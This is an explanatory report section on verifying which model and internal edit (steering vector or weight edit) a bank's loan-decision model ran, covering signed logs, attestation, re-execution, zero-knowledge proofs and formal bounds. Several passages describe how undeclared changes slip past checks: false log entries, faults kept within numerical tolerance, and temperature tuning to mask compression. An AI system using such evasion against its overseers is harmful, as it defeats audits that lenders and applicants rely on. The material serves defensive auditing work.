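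*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) introduces a test of whether a steering vector's effect is specific to the concept it is named for. The researchers took a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false beliefs and compared it with three sets of 320 other directions. They scaled every direction to disturb ordinary text by the same amount. On average, the real vector had a larger effect than every direction in the first two sets. They made the third set by randomly swapping the labels within the vector's pairs of examples and rebuilding it. Four of those directions had a larger effect than the real vector, enough for it to fail the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance.

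That failure is hard to interpret, because all four directions pointed nearly the same way as the real vector and so would naturally have a similar effect. The vector also did no better than any of the three sets on the examples where it worked worst, and this failure matters more to the bank. Luo and colleagues had not measured how easily a good vector could pass this part of the test, so the result leaves the label unproven without showing that it is wrong. They also recorded the hash of each direction before they looked at the test results, as the bank's record does, which prevents anyone from quietly swapping in a better vector afterwards.

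The bank's name for its edit, the "thin-credit vector", is also an interpretation, since the vector may partly encode age. The record should list the formula, the measured effect and the interpretation separately, with the evidence for each. The bank also shouldn't cite such an interpretation as the reason for its decision in a refusal letter.

### Signatures and lists of parts

The bank can build much of the edit record with existing tools. Model signing lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has altered it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which the publisher lists the hash of every file, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer, then signs the whole list. Since the format accepts any type of file, the bank could include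 its steering vector and the plug-in's configuration.

A signature is useful only if someone checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue in this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking signatures as servers download models is still a manual step. If the bank's server checked the signed configuration at every start, it would detect the engineer's new strength at the next restart. It would not detect a strength sent with a single request, because no signed file would have changed. A weight edit, by contrast, always changes a file, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation requires new hashes and a new signature.

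A software bill of materials lists a program's components. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for AI systems. These include the system's components, the date of its latest update, and the version and hash of each model. The bank could list its vector as a component. But a bill of materials describes a version of a system, so the bank would still need a decision log to record which edit it used for each applicant's file.

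Sharif objects in an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not a standard) that the common formats for these lists offer no cryptographic verification. The G7 group does include the list author's signature among its elements. The signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it, but the author may still have left something out.

Ojewale and colleagues offer a simple format and an open-source library for the decision log. Each event has a time, an actor, a type, identifiers for the model and deployment, free-form details and the two hashes for the chain. They include an event type for changes to the serving configuration, which suits a change in the edit's strength. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers log inputs, parameters, outputs and reasoning, and that deployers protect the logs against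 tampering. Neither is a binding standard, and a bank with legal logging requirements has to check any format against those requirements.

### Rebuilding the edit from its ingredients

With signatures and lists, an outsider can check that a vector is the one the bank approved, but not that it came from the 600 files in the record. Software developers address a similar problem with reproducible builds. If a developer publishes a program's source code and the tools that compiled it, anyone can compile it again and check that the result matches the published program bit for bit. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of packages in one version of Debian, a widely used operating system, pass this test.

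*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes the same for AI models. Developers would list every input to training, including the exact data, code, seeds and hardware. They would make training deterministic or, where that is not feasible, state how much numerical difference they allow and how to test for it. Independent groups would rebuild models and publish the hashes. A system that modifies itself would keep a signed log of every modification, and could add entries but not delete them.

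The main obstacle is cost. Hatta concedes that fully reproducing a trillion-parameter model is not a realistic demand at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small, specialised models.

The proposal suits internal edits better than whole models, because rebuilding a simple edit takes so little compute. To recompute the loan vector, an outside firm would run the model once on each of the 600 files, which should take one GPU a few minutes. On different hardware, the result would probably not match to the last bit, so the bank should state in advance how close it has to be, for example a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. A similarity of 0.9 would suggest that the vector came from different files or code. The firm would need customers' loan files, so the bank would have to share them under a confidentiality agreement and keep them for as long as it might need to defend the edit.

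## Proving to an outsider which model and edit ran

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed a log entry since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. On 18 March, the bank's engineer could have left the logging code set to record a strength of 1.5 while the server applied 2.0, and every hash would still be valid. A log can also miss an edit made in a part of the software that the logging code does not cover. An examiner who doubts the bank, or a bank that doubts its vendor, needs evidence from the computation itself.

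### Why outputs cannot identify the edit

The examiner can't always work out the edit from the model's answers, and Camargo's proof of this, from August 2026, is short. For one fixed input, let $P(w)$ be the probability that the original model gives token $w$, and let $Q(w)$ be any other set of probabilities. The only condition is that $Q$ gives no chance to a token that has none under $P$. Now add this adjustment to each token's logit:

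$$s(w) = \log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

Softmax turns an addition to a logit into a multiplication of the probability, so each token's new probability is proportional to

$$P(w)\,e^{s(w)} = P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

Since $Q$ already sums to one, the adjusted model produces exactly $Q$. A second model whose weights give $Q$ without any adjustment would have the same output distribution, so an outsider could not tell the two systems apart from any number of samples.

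The two-token loan model shows how this works. Suppose someone wants it to refer a file 80% of the time.

| | "Approve" | "Refer" |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Original probability | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Wanted probability | 20% | 80% |
| Adjustment | −1.30 | +1.09 |
| New logit | 0.70 | 2.09 |

The new logits differ by 1.39, which makes "refer" four times as likely as "approve". A model whose edited weights produced logits of 1.00 and 2.39 would behave identically on this file.

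The proof covers one input at a time. To imitate the weight-edited model on every file, the software must recalculate the adjustment for each file and token, which might mean running the other model alongside. A single fixed steering vector usually can't imitate it on every file. Outputs from many files can therefore make a simple explanation more or less likely, but they can't rule out a complicated one. The condition on $Q$ is easy to meet, because softmax gives every token some probability unless a setting such as top-p removes it. Camargo makes a conceptual argument and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models.

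The examiner can't tell the two systems apart from the token probabilities alone, because both would show the same ones. If she can run the original weights herself for comparison, she will get 2.00 and 1.00 and know that something else changed the result. Camargo also lists internal measurements and attestation as ways to settle the question.

### Signed logs and attested hardware

Signing a log takes almost no computation. The signature shows that the key's holder vouched for an entry, but if the bank holds the key, an outsider must still trust the bank that the entry is accurate.

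Hardware attestation uses a signing key that the processor protects from the bank. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with the key. The examiner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hash with the bank's edit record.

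Camargo proposes a single signature covering the time and hashes of the weights, run-time policies, sampler settings and serving code. The run-time policies include any activation edits, so for the loan model the signature would cover the steering vector, its strength and its layer as well as the Llama file.

An attestation made only at start-up would miss an edit that arrives later, such as a new strength sent with a single request, so the attested code must either refuse overrides or sign the settings it applied to each request. The protected area must also include the GPU, where the model computes its activations. Even then, the examiner has to trust the chip maker, and she has to read the code to know what it does with the vector.

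### Running the model again

An examiner who has the weights can rerun some of the bank's decisions instead of trusting its hardware. If she has the same type of GPU, the same software and a repeatable engine, she can require every logit to match to the last bit.

Rerunning can be faster than the original run, because the engine reads the finished text instead of generating it. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the throughput gain at three to five times. For an exact match, though, the engine must give the same logits for a token whether it reads or generates it, and Qin and colleagues found that some deterministic modes do not.

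If the examiner's hardware differs from the bank's, she has to allow for small rounding differences even when the bank is honest. Karvonen and colleagues designed their main method, Token-DiFR, for this situation. The bank and the examiner use the same seed, so both add the same noise to the logits before picking the token with the highest total. At each token, the examiner subtracts the total for the bank's token from her highest total. In the earlier example of seeded sampling, the totals were 2.6 for "approve", 2.95 for "decline" and 1.3 for "refer". If the bank reports "decline", the score is 0. If it reports "refer", the score is 1.65, which rounding would rarely explain. The examiner averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with runs she knows used the declared model and edit.

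Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, with about a million tokens per configuration. Honest runs matched the examiner's choice on over 98% of tokens. The figures below are for detecting a change with false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches.

| Undeclared change | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 |
| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
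| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B | A few thousand |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0, Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed GPUs | Not reliable with the basic score |

At that threshold, an examiner who checked 1,000 honest batches could wrongly flag about ten, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than a penalty. The shared seed makes cheating harder. A provider could compress the model and then tune the temperature to hide the change. This reduced detection almost to chance for a cruder method, which measures only the probability that the examiner's model assigns to each token, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

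The researchers did not test steering vectors or edits to single facts. Their results suggest that small edits would be hard to detect, because over 95% of tokens often still matched after minor changes. The loan model's edit mainly affects the label, so each file may supply only one useful token.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, gets a stronger signal from the model's activations. The provider compresses them into a short list of numbers and sends it with the answer. The method detected 4-bit compression of the model within two tokens. But the list shows only that the activations match the text, not that the model chose the text. A bank employee could type "refer", run it through the correct model and send a list that matches perfectly.

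The examiner's copy of the sampler has to match too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models. If top-p leaves only one possible token, Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. If a checker draws one anyway, its random numbers no longer line up with Ollama's for the rest of the answer, although nobody has cheated.

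Any tolerance can also let real changes go undetected. Chen inserted faults into the arithmetic of a compressed Qwen model, including five plausible mistakes in scaling and rounding. Four of the five escaped every check in every test because they never moved an output by more than one bfloat16 step. That was also the smallest tolerance that allowed for legitimate differences. A very small change in the loan edit's strength could similarly go unnoticed. Chen's power-of-two scales help because they let the checker require equality.

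### Proofs that need no trust in the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check an answer without having the weights, using a GPU or trusting the provider's machines. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the weights. It then writes the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. Checking random combinations of these equations will almost certainly expose a false value. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof does not reveal the weights.

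Until recently, such proofs worked only for small models or required extreme amounts of computation. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for three sizes of GPT-2 took 104 to 526 seconds on a CPU, with only 16 tokens of text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a speed of 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

Two systems from November 2026 are far ahead of that. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. It runs at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, or nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. Solberg's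 *Sable* (2026) tested the second system, Sable, on Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
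| Time to check on a CPU | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling? | No | Yes |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. Solberg reports that Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That would be too expensive for a busy chatbot, but the bank has only 2,000 thin-credit applications a year. At Solberg's price, proving all of them would cost about $128, plus staff time and storage.

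The bigger difficulty is that both systems prove that an integer version of the model ran, not the floating-point version that most firms serve. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the usual 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions, although its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general exam. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. The bank would have to serve the integer version to its applicants and repeat all its tests on it.

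The proof would also have to cover any internal edit. For a weight edit, the bank would commit to the new weights, which takes FlashProve about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Steering is harder because the vector has to be part of the calculation that the system proves. If the bank left the vector out, it would have no valid proof for any label that steering changed. It could still use the unedited model to prove a label that stayed the same, but then the edit would not have affected the applicant's result.

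By default, FlashProve checks only the last token of a text, which could be enough for a one-word label. A looser policy covers every token of a longer reply. Anthropic's collaborators used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol secure, but that result does not cover the fast program customers would use to check proofs. The two checkers agreed on every test proof.

Some newer designs try to avoid the integer version or reduce the computation. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving ordinary floating-point answers, including sampled ones, by setting a rounding rule for each operation. Any slack in those rules would raise the same problem as the tolerance in Chen's tests. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all its intermediate values and then reveals a small part of them. For Llama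 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with the older system zkLLM.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers and includes one run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Sampling works especially poorly for internal edits because an edit may touch only one layer. An examiner who checked 8 of 80 layers at random would have a 10% chance of picking the edited one. Repeating the check with fresh samples would improve her odds.

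### Choosing between the four

| Evidence | Extra cost | Maturity | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Almost none | In use | That an entry was true when the software wrote it |
| Hardware attestation | Special hardware and set-up, but no second run | Available from some cloud providers | Anything the signed hashes do not cover |
| Re-execution | A second run of each file checked | Usable now by anyone with the weights | Files nobody reran, and changes within the tolerance |
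| Zero-knowledge proof | About 40 to 95 times the computing | Research prototypes | Anything outside the proved calculation, such as how the bank chose the prompt |

Exact re-execution is probably the best option for the bank, which already needs a repeatable engine and stored inputs for its own investigations. An examiner can choose which files to rerun after the bank has finalized its log. A vendor that will not share its weights has to offer attestation or a zero-knowledge proof instead.

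All four methods establish only what ran. If the bank's vector partly encodes age and the bank declares it accurately, the signature will still be valid, the replay will match and the proof will pass. Camargo likewise notes that attestation can show that a declared policy ran, but not that the policy is fair, justified or legal. Judging that depends on the tests in the edit record and on people who can reject the edit.

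### What providers offer their customers

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty ways of overseeing deployed models by how ready they are. The ratings draw on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated 22 May 2026.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Usage records, request tracing, signed tool calls, output filters, rate limits, off-switches |
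| Two to three years away | 2 | Attested inference, logs of which experts a model used |
| Needs more research | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, hardware-backed certificates for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy records for each request |

A bank could not use any of the fifteen deployable methods to find out whether its provider had steered the model's activations. "Deployable" means only that some commercial product provides the basic technology. For example, Anthropic signs the reasoning blocks that Claude produces so that its own service can recognise them later. An outside examiner cannot use that signature to determine which weights or edits produced the block.

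Attested inference is closer to being available than its rating may suggest. Google sells protected virtual machines, and NVIDIA documents this protection for its H100 and B200 GPUs. Ansari found that none of the four providers offered attested inference through its model service, and attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using this approach to protect model weights and users' data. A bank that runs an open model on rented machines could set up attestation itself.

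Ansari wrote that zero-knowledge proofs had been demonstrated only for small models, but that is out of date now that FlashProve has been released. Customers still can't buy such proofs for Claude. Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no commercial use for FlashProve and calls the code an unmaintained research artifact.

Most of the methods also assume that whoever runs the model is honest. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 inadequate against a state-level operator trying to deceive an inspector, and the other three only partly adequate. A bank or its vendor has far fewer resources than a state, but an examiner still has to ask whether the firm under examination could have faked each record.

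### Finding a weight edit that nobody declared

Someone could also change the model file before the bank loads it. Behavioural tests can miss a narrow edit because most inputs don't trigger it. After a rank-one edit, for example, an input that doesn't overlap with the edit's target input $k$ gives exactly the same output as before, so the model may get the same score on a general exam.

If an undeclared edit changes the label on one file in 1,000, the examiner would need about 3,000 random files for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and she would also have to notice that its label was wrong. Exact replay against trusted weights removes the need to judge the labels, because any changed logit shows up in the comparison.

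Checking a file hash takes much less work and detects even a one-bit change, including one that rarely affects an answer. The examiner compares the hash of the bank's file with one that the developer published. If the bank compressed the model, the hashes will differ even if nobody tampered with it. Someone then has to repeat the compression from the original file, which requires the settings that Liu and Tsai found publishers leaving out.

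When two hashes differ, the examiner can subtract one set of weights from the other. A single rank-one edit changes one matrix, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the same list of numbers, apart from rounding. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many matrices in less regular ways. The difference can therefore show where an edit was made and suggest what kind it was, but finding its purpose takes further tests.

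Neither a hash nor a subtraction helps if the developer made the edit before publishing the file, because the examiner has no clean copy to compare with. She can look for odd behaviour or unusual patterns in the weights, but finding none would not prove that the model is unedited.

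## Moving from a measured effect to a guarantee

Suppose the edited loan model labels 300 out of 300 thin-credit files "refer", and an examiner confirms that the declared edit ran every time. The bank still has only a measurement, and the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. To promise that no thin-credit applicant will get an automatic approval, the bank needs a proof or a mechanism that covers every such file. The table ranks the available assurances by how much they establish about a real system, from weakest to strongest.

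| Assurance | What it assumes | What it establishes | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability proof for steering | The model responds to steering in a simple, linear way | The average error settles down | A simplified equation |
| Sampling bound | Future inputs come from the same source as the samples | Which outcomes are at least, say, 5% likely | Any model the bank can run |
| Sound bound for one prompt | Fixed weights, a short answer and temperature 1 | A range for the probability of an acceptable answer | 70 billion parameters, 32 tokens |
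| Compact proof | Nothing about the network, but a useful result needs a good explanation of it | A minimum accuracy over a stated set of inputs | One-layer models |
| Enforced rule | The code works and reads correct data | Every output obeys the rule | Any model |

### Stability proofs for steering

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, measures the gap between a system's state and its target and corrects for it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that common forms of steering, including adding and removing a direction, amount to the simplest kind of controller, which makes a correction proportional to the gap. In steering, the gap is the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples, and the controller corrects it layer by layer.

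Such a controller usually stops short of its target. Suppose steering removes half the gap at each layer, while the network adds 0.3 to it. The gap settles at 0.6, where steering removes 0.3 and the network adds it back. If steering removes three quarters of the gap, 0.4 remains. If it subtracts more than twice the gap, each correction overshoots the target by more than the original gap, so the gap grows.

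Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Proportional steering is stable at suitable strengths, but it leaves some error when a disturbance persists. Their method, PID Steering, adds one term that accumulates past errors, so the correction keeps growing until the error is gone, and another that damps the overshoot. On Qwen2.5-3B, plain steering levelled off with part of the original error remaining, while PID Steering reduced it to nearly zero.

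But this gap is an average over examples, so it can reach zero even when one loan file falls well short of the target and another goes well past it. The theorem therefore doesn't address the problem Braun measured, where steering worked on average but moved about a third of the answers the wrong way.

In 2026, Eshraghi and colleagues published a stability proof for CLABS, their controller that decides which tokens to steer. It tracks an alignment score $s_t$, which measures how far the activation at token $t$ points in the wanted direction. They assume that the score follows a linear equation:

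$$s_{t+1} = \phi s_t + (1-\phi)\beta_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t$$

Here φ is the share of the score that carries over to the next token, $\beta_0$ is the score without steering, and $\eta_t$ is noise. The term $m_t$ is 1 if the software steers the token and 0 if not, and $g$ is the size of the resulting push. The controller reacts to the current error with strength $\kappa_p$ and to a running average of recent errors with strength $\kappa_i$. If β is the weight of the newest error in that average, the loop is stable when

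$$0 \le \phi - g\kappa_p < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+\phi-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}$$

With φ = 0.8, $g$ = 0.5, β = 0.2 and $\kappa_p$ = 0.4, the first quantity is 0.6 and $\kappa_i$ can be anything below 28.8. But a value near that limit would probably keep pushing the steering probability to 0 or 1, where the equation does not apply.

"Stable" means that the average score converges and its variation stays bounded. The average can still settle below its target, because old errors gradually lose weight in the running average. With a target of 1, an unsteered score of 0 and a baseline steering probability of 0.2, the average score in the example settles at 0.75 when $\kappa_i$ is 0 and at 0.875 when $\kappa_i$ is 0.8.

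Eshraghi and colleagues state that their result certifies the linear approximation and is not a worst-case guarantee for the full model. In a real network, the effect of steering may differ from file to file. The controller also regulates a score at one layer, and later layers can still produce "approve" even when that score is perfectly regulated. A bank can use the proof to avoid settings that would make the steering oscillate, but not to guarantee which label the model will output.

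### Sampling bounds

Sampling requires no assumptions about how a network responds. In January 2026, researchers at Apple and two universities released a toolkit for measuring how far a user can control a model. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow two definitions from control theory:

- An outcome is **reachable** from a starting prompt if some choice of control inputs produces it.
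- A model is **controllable** over a set of outcomes if every starting prompt can reach all of them.

For the bank, the starting prompt could be a loan file, the control input the strength of the edit, and the outcome the label. "Refer" is reachable for a file if some strength produces it. The model is controllable over all three labels if every label is reachable for every file.

Trying every input is impossible, so Cheng and colleagues draw inputs at random and record the outcomes. They prove that the number of samples $m$ is large enough if

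$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of possible outcomes, $p$ is the smallest probability worth detecting, and δ is the accepted risk of missing something. The second term extends the calculation behind the bank's 1% bound from one outcome to $N$. The chance of missing at least one of them is no more than $N(1-p)^m$, and setting this equal to δ gives the term.

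With 10 possible outcomes and both δ and $p$ at 0.05, the formula gives 103.3. So 104 samples are enough to see every outcome that is at least 5% likely, with 95% confidence. They often miss rarer outcomes:

| Probability of an outcome | Chance that 104 samples miss it | Samples needed to find all outcomes this likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 104 |
| 1% | 35% | 528 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5,296 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 52,981 |

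Cheng and colleagues call an outcome unreachable, with confidence 1 − δ, if it never appears in the samples. This holds only if "unreachable" means less likely than $p$ under the chosen mix of inputs. A wrongful "approve" that occurs once in 1,000 runs, which is the kind of error the bank is worried about, would usually not appear in 104 samples.

They also calculate how many starting prompts to test. To find the outcomes that at least 90% of prompts can reach, with an error and a risk of 5% each, the bank would need 57 files. But the confidence levels for the files multiply, so if the bank took 104 samples per file, at 95% confidence each, its confidence in the combined result would be only about 5%. Taking 194 samples per file raises the combined confidence to about 92% and requires roughly 11,000 runs.

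The framework allows any control input, including activation steering, but the experiments used prompts. Cheng and colleagues asked small models for text with a given formality, length or average word length, and corrected them over up to five turns. Control turned out to be fragile:

- With no examples in the prompt, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could reach the full range of formality. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, and SmolLM3-3B still couldn't.
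- Qwen3-4B was also fully controllable when asked for an even or odd number, but it reached only 7% of the range for average word length.
- SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number correctly, yet it was not controllable on that task, because the result depended on the opening of the conversation.

Larger Qwen models did better, and the largest one tested, with 14 billion parameters, did best. On a scale from 0 to 1, it still missed the requested formality by an average of about 0.25, while random answers would miss by 0.33.

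A bank can't tell from these results how steering would perform, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't apply to a new mix of inputs, a new measurement or new starting prompts. To keep its promise, the bank also needs the steering strength it has deployed to produce "refer" on every thin-credit file, whereas reachability establishes only that some strength produces "refer".

### Bounds on every answer to one prompt

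When a model samples its answers, even thousands of runs may miss an unlikely one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating a range that must contain the probability of an acceptable answer to a given prompt. A fixed program checks whether an answer is acceptable, for example by searching the finished answer for forbidden words.

Their software searches the tree of possible answers and always continues with the most likely unresolved one. Suppose the bank wants to know how likely the loan model is to avoid "approve" on one file, and the model may add a comment after the label.

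1. At the start, the range is 0% to 100%.
2. One run of the model gives the probabilities for the first token: 70% for "refer", 20% for "approve" and 10% for everything else.
3. A second run shows that an answer starting with "refer" ends there 80% of the time. This acceptable answer has a probability of 56%, so the lower end rises to 56%.
4. A third run shows that an answer starting with "approve" ends there 90% of the time. This unacceptable answer has a probability of 18%, so the upper end falls to 82%.

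The remaining 26% is unresolved, but the range is already valid. If the bank requires at least 90% of answers to be acceptable, three runs are enough to prove that this file fails.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, wrapping each request in instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable answer was at least 90%, risky if it was lower, and open if their range for that probability included values on both sides of the threshold. On the task of completing code securely, Llama 3.3 70B was risky on 155 prompts and safe on 25, and 120 stayed open. For each of the five models, between 120 and 161 prompts stayed open on this task. Each prompt took about two minutes, with answers limited to 32 tokens.

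The bounds hold for the tested weights and prompts at temperature 1. The method should also work with an internal edit, because it needs only the next-token probabilities, which the bank can compute with the edit on. But the bank uses greedy decoding on a repeatable engine, so each file has only one answer, which the bank can get from a single run. The method would help more with a sampled letter to the applicant, although a letter runs to hundreds of tokens and the tree grows rapidly with length.

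The researchers also tested whether a reasoning model's answer follows from its reasoning. They sampled pieces of reasoning that contained secure draft code, then bounded the probability that the final code was also secure. For 22% of these pieces from one model and 49% from another, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. An underwriter therefore can't infer from sound reasoning that the model's label is sound.

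### Proofs that cover every input

A proof could in principle cover all possible loan files at once. The *compact proofs* approach, from 2024, uses an explanation of how a network works to make such a proof short enough to compute. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a program takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case lower bound on the model's accuracy over a stated set of inputs.

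*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small models that pick the largest number in a list. There are 100 million possible lists of four numbers from 1 to 100, and a brute-force proof has to run the model on all of them. Suppose someone works out that attention favours the larger of any two numbers and that a later step copies the favoured one. The proof then needs to check about 10,000 pairs for the attention and 100 numbers for the copying. It also needs a limit on how much the rest of the model could affect the result.

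If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the bound is still valid, but it may be too low to be useful. The researchers therefore suggest using the bound to grade explanations. A vendor that logs "misconception feature reduced" would have much better support for that label if it led to a tight bound on the model's behavior.

The obstacle to a guarantee is the part of the network that nobody can explain. A proof has to allow for the largest effect this part could have at every step, and these allowances compound. If each of the loan model's 32 layers could shift the gap between two labels by 0.1 logits in unexplained ways, and the shifts merely added up, the total allowance would be 3.2 logits. "Approve" led "refer" by only 1.5 logits in the first loan example, so the proof could not rule out "refer" overtaking it.

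The 2024 proofs covered one-layer models made only of attention, without normalisation or multilayer perceptrons, the other main type of block in a language model. The loan model has both in every layer. *Evaluating Explanations* lists follow-up work from 2024 and 2025, but proving how a model with 8 billion parameters reads loan files would be a very different task. Someone would also have to define "thin credit history" mathematically for every possible text. A minimum accuracy of 99% would still allow the model to get one file in a hundred wrong.

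### Rules outside the model

The bank can get a guarantee today by restricting the network's output instead of trying to prove something about the network itself. One way is constrained decoding, in which the software removes every disallowed token before picking one. In the first loan example, the stray token "pending" had a probability of 1.9% at temperature 1. If the software allows only the three labels, "pending" can never appear, and the probability of "approve" rises from 63.7% to 64.9%. This guarantees the form of the answer but does not make the model better at choosing among the labels.

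A rule engine, ordinary software that applies written rules, can also guarantee something about the content. For example, it could change the label to "refer" whenever a file has no income statement. An auditor can confirm from those few lines of code that no such file is labelled "approve", whatever the model does. The guarantee holds only if every label passes through this code and the system correctly records whether a file has an income statement. If a language model makes that record by reading scanned documents, a misreading can let a file with no income statement be approved.

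Calling a system "deterministic" can obscure this dependence. *Decoupling Intelligence from Governance* (2026) introduces a "deterministic middleware layer" that compares questions and answers with stored policies by similarity of meaning. Software that always makes the same comparison can still fail to match a question to the policy that applies. The layer was tested on 150 financial questions, each run three times. With it, another language model judged 83.2% of the answers compliant, up from 63.7% without it. This is a useful improvement, but nearly 17% of the answers still failed.

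Human approval is another form of enforcement. A payment system can block any loan that lacks an underwriter's digital signature. But the signature doesn't guarantee that the underwriter read the file, and someone who signs hundreds of correct recommendations may stop checking for errors.

### An experiment with hard rules at a bank

The most relevant test comes from Santander's AI lab. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, gave Llama 3.1 70B 300 synthetic banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. The model had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each one. In one version, the policy was only text in the prompt. The other added hard rules, called gates, that could settle a case without the model or overrule it:

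| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| Amount above $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
| Any insider-dealing flag | Escalate |
| Less than 15% of the information present | Defer |

The second version also had the model produce three candidate answers, selected one of them, and rejected reasons that were too short or repetitive. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. The share of deferrals with no useful explanation fell from 27% to 7%, but this drop was not statistically significant because there were so few deferrals.

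The gates decided 32.7% of the cases, and their deferrals got perfect marks automatically because they used a template that names the rule and the missing information. About 41% of the deferrals the model wrote itself were still empty. The gates replaced some of the model's poor explanations but didn't make the model write better ones.

Taking clear-cut decisions away from the model, which the researchers credit for the improvement, can't fully explain the gain in accuracy. Even if the gates were right every time, the gated version must have got at least 86% of the remaining cases right to reach 91% overall. The text-only version got at most 63% of those cases right, even if it failed every case that a gate would have decided. Something else in the gated version must have helped, perhaps the choice among three candidates. The researchers switched off its parts one at a time, but they reported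 the effect on explanations, not on accuracy.

The answer key also favours this kind of system, because the researchers set the correct decisions with rules based on risk scores, flags and missing information, which the gates also use. A real loan has no such key, and its outcome may not be clear for years.

In a harder test, the researchers removed information from the files. Accuracy with the gates fell to 39%, but the explanations still scored well. They conclude that enforcement can preserve the quality of governance even when the decisions get worse. This is partly true by construction, since the templates always score perfectly. The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret because the answer key was still based on the complete files, so a system could lose marks for sensibly deferring an incomplete one.

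When the researchers changed the order and tone of a case but kept its numbers, the decision still changed in 33% of cases with the text policy and 26% with the gates. A gate that reads only numbers gives the same result for both versions, so the changes that remained with the gates came from cases that the model decided.

### Models that can only choose

Some developers now build the restriction into the product. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that can't write text. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a customer sends Jev data and typed questions and gets back structured answers for other software to use. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) gives the example of sorting messages from possible sponsors. The developer lists three product categories, Jev returns a probability for each, and ordinary code sends a price list only if the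 probabilities are high enough. IO+'s *Dutch AI model Metis takes on US giants in automated decisions* (2026) describes a European rival that works in much the same way.

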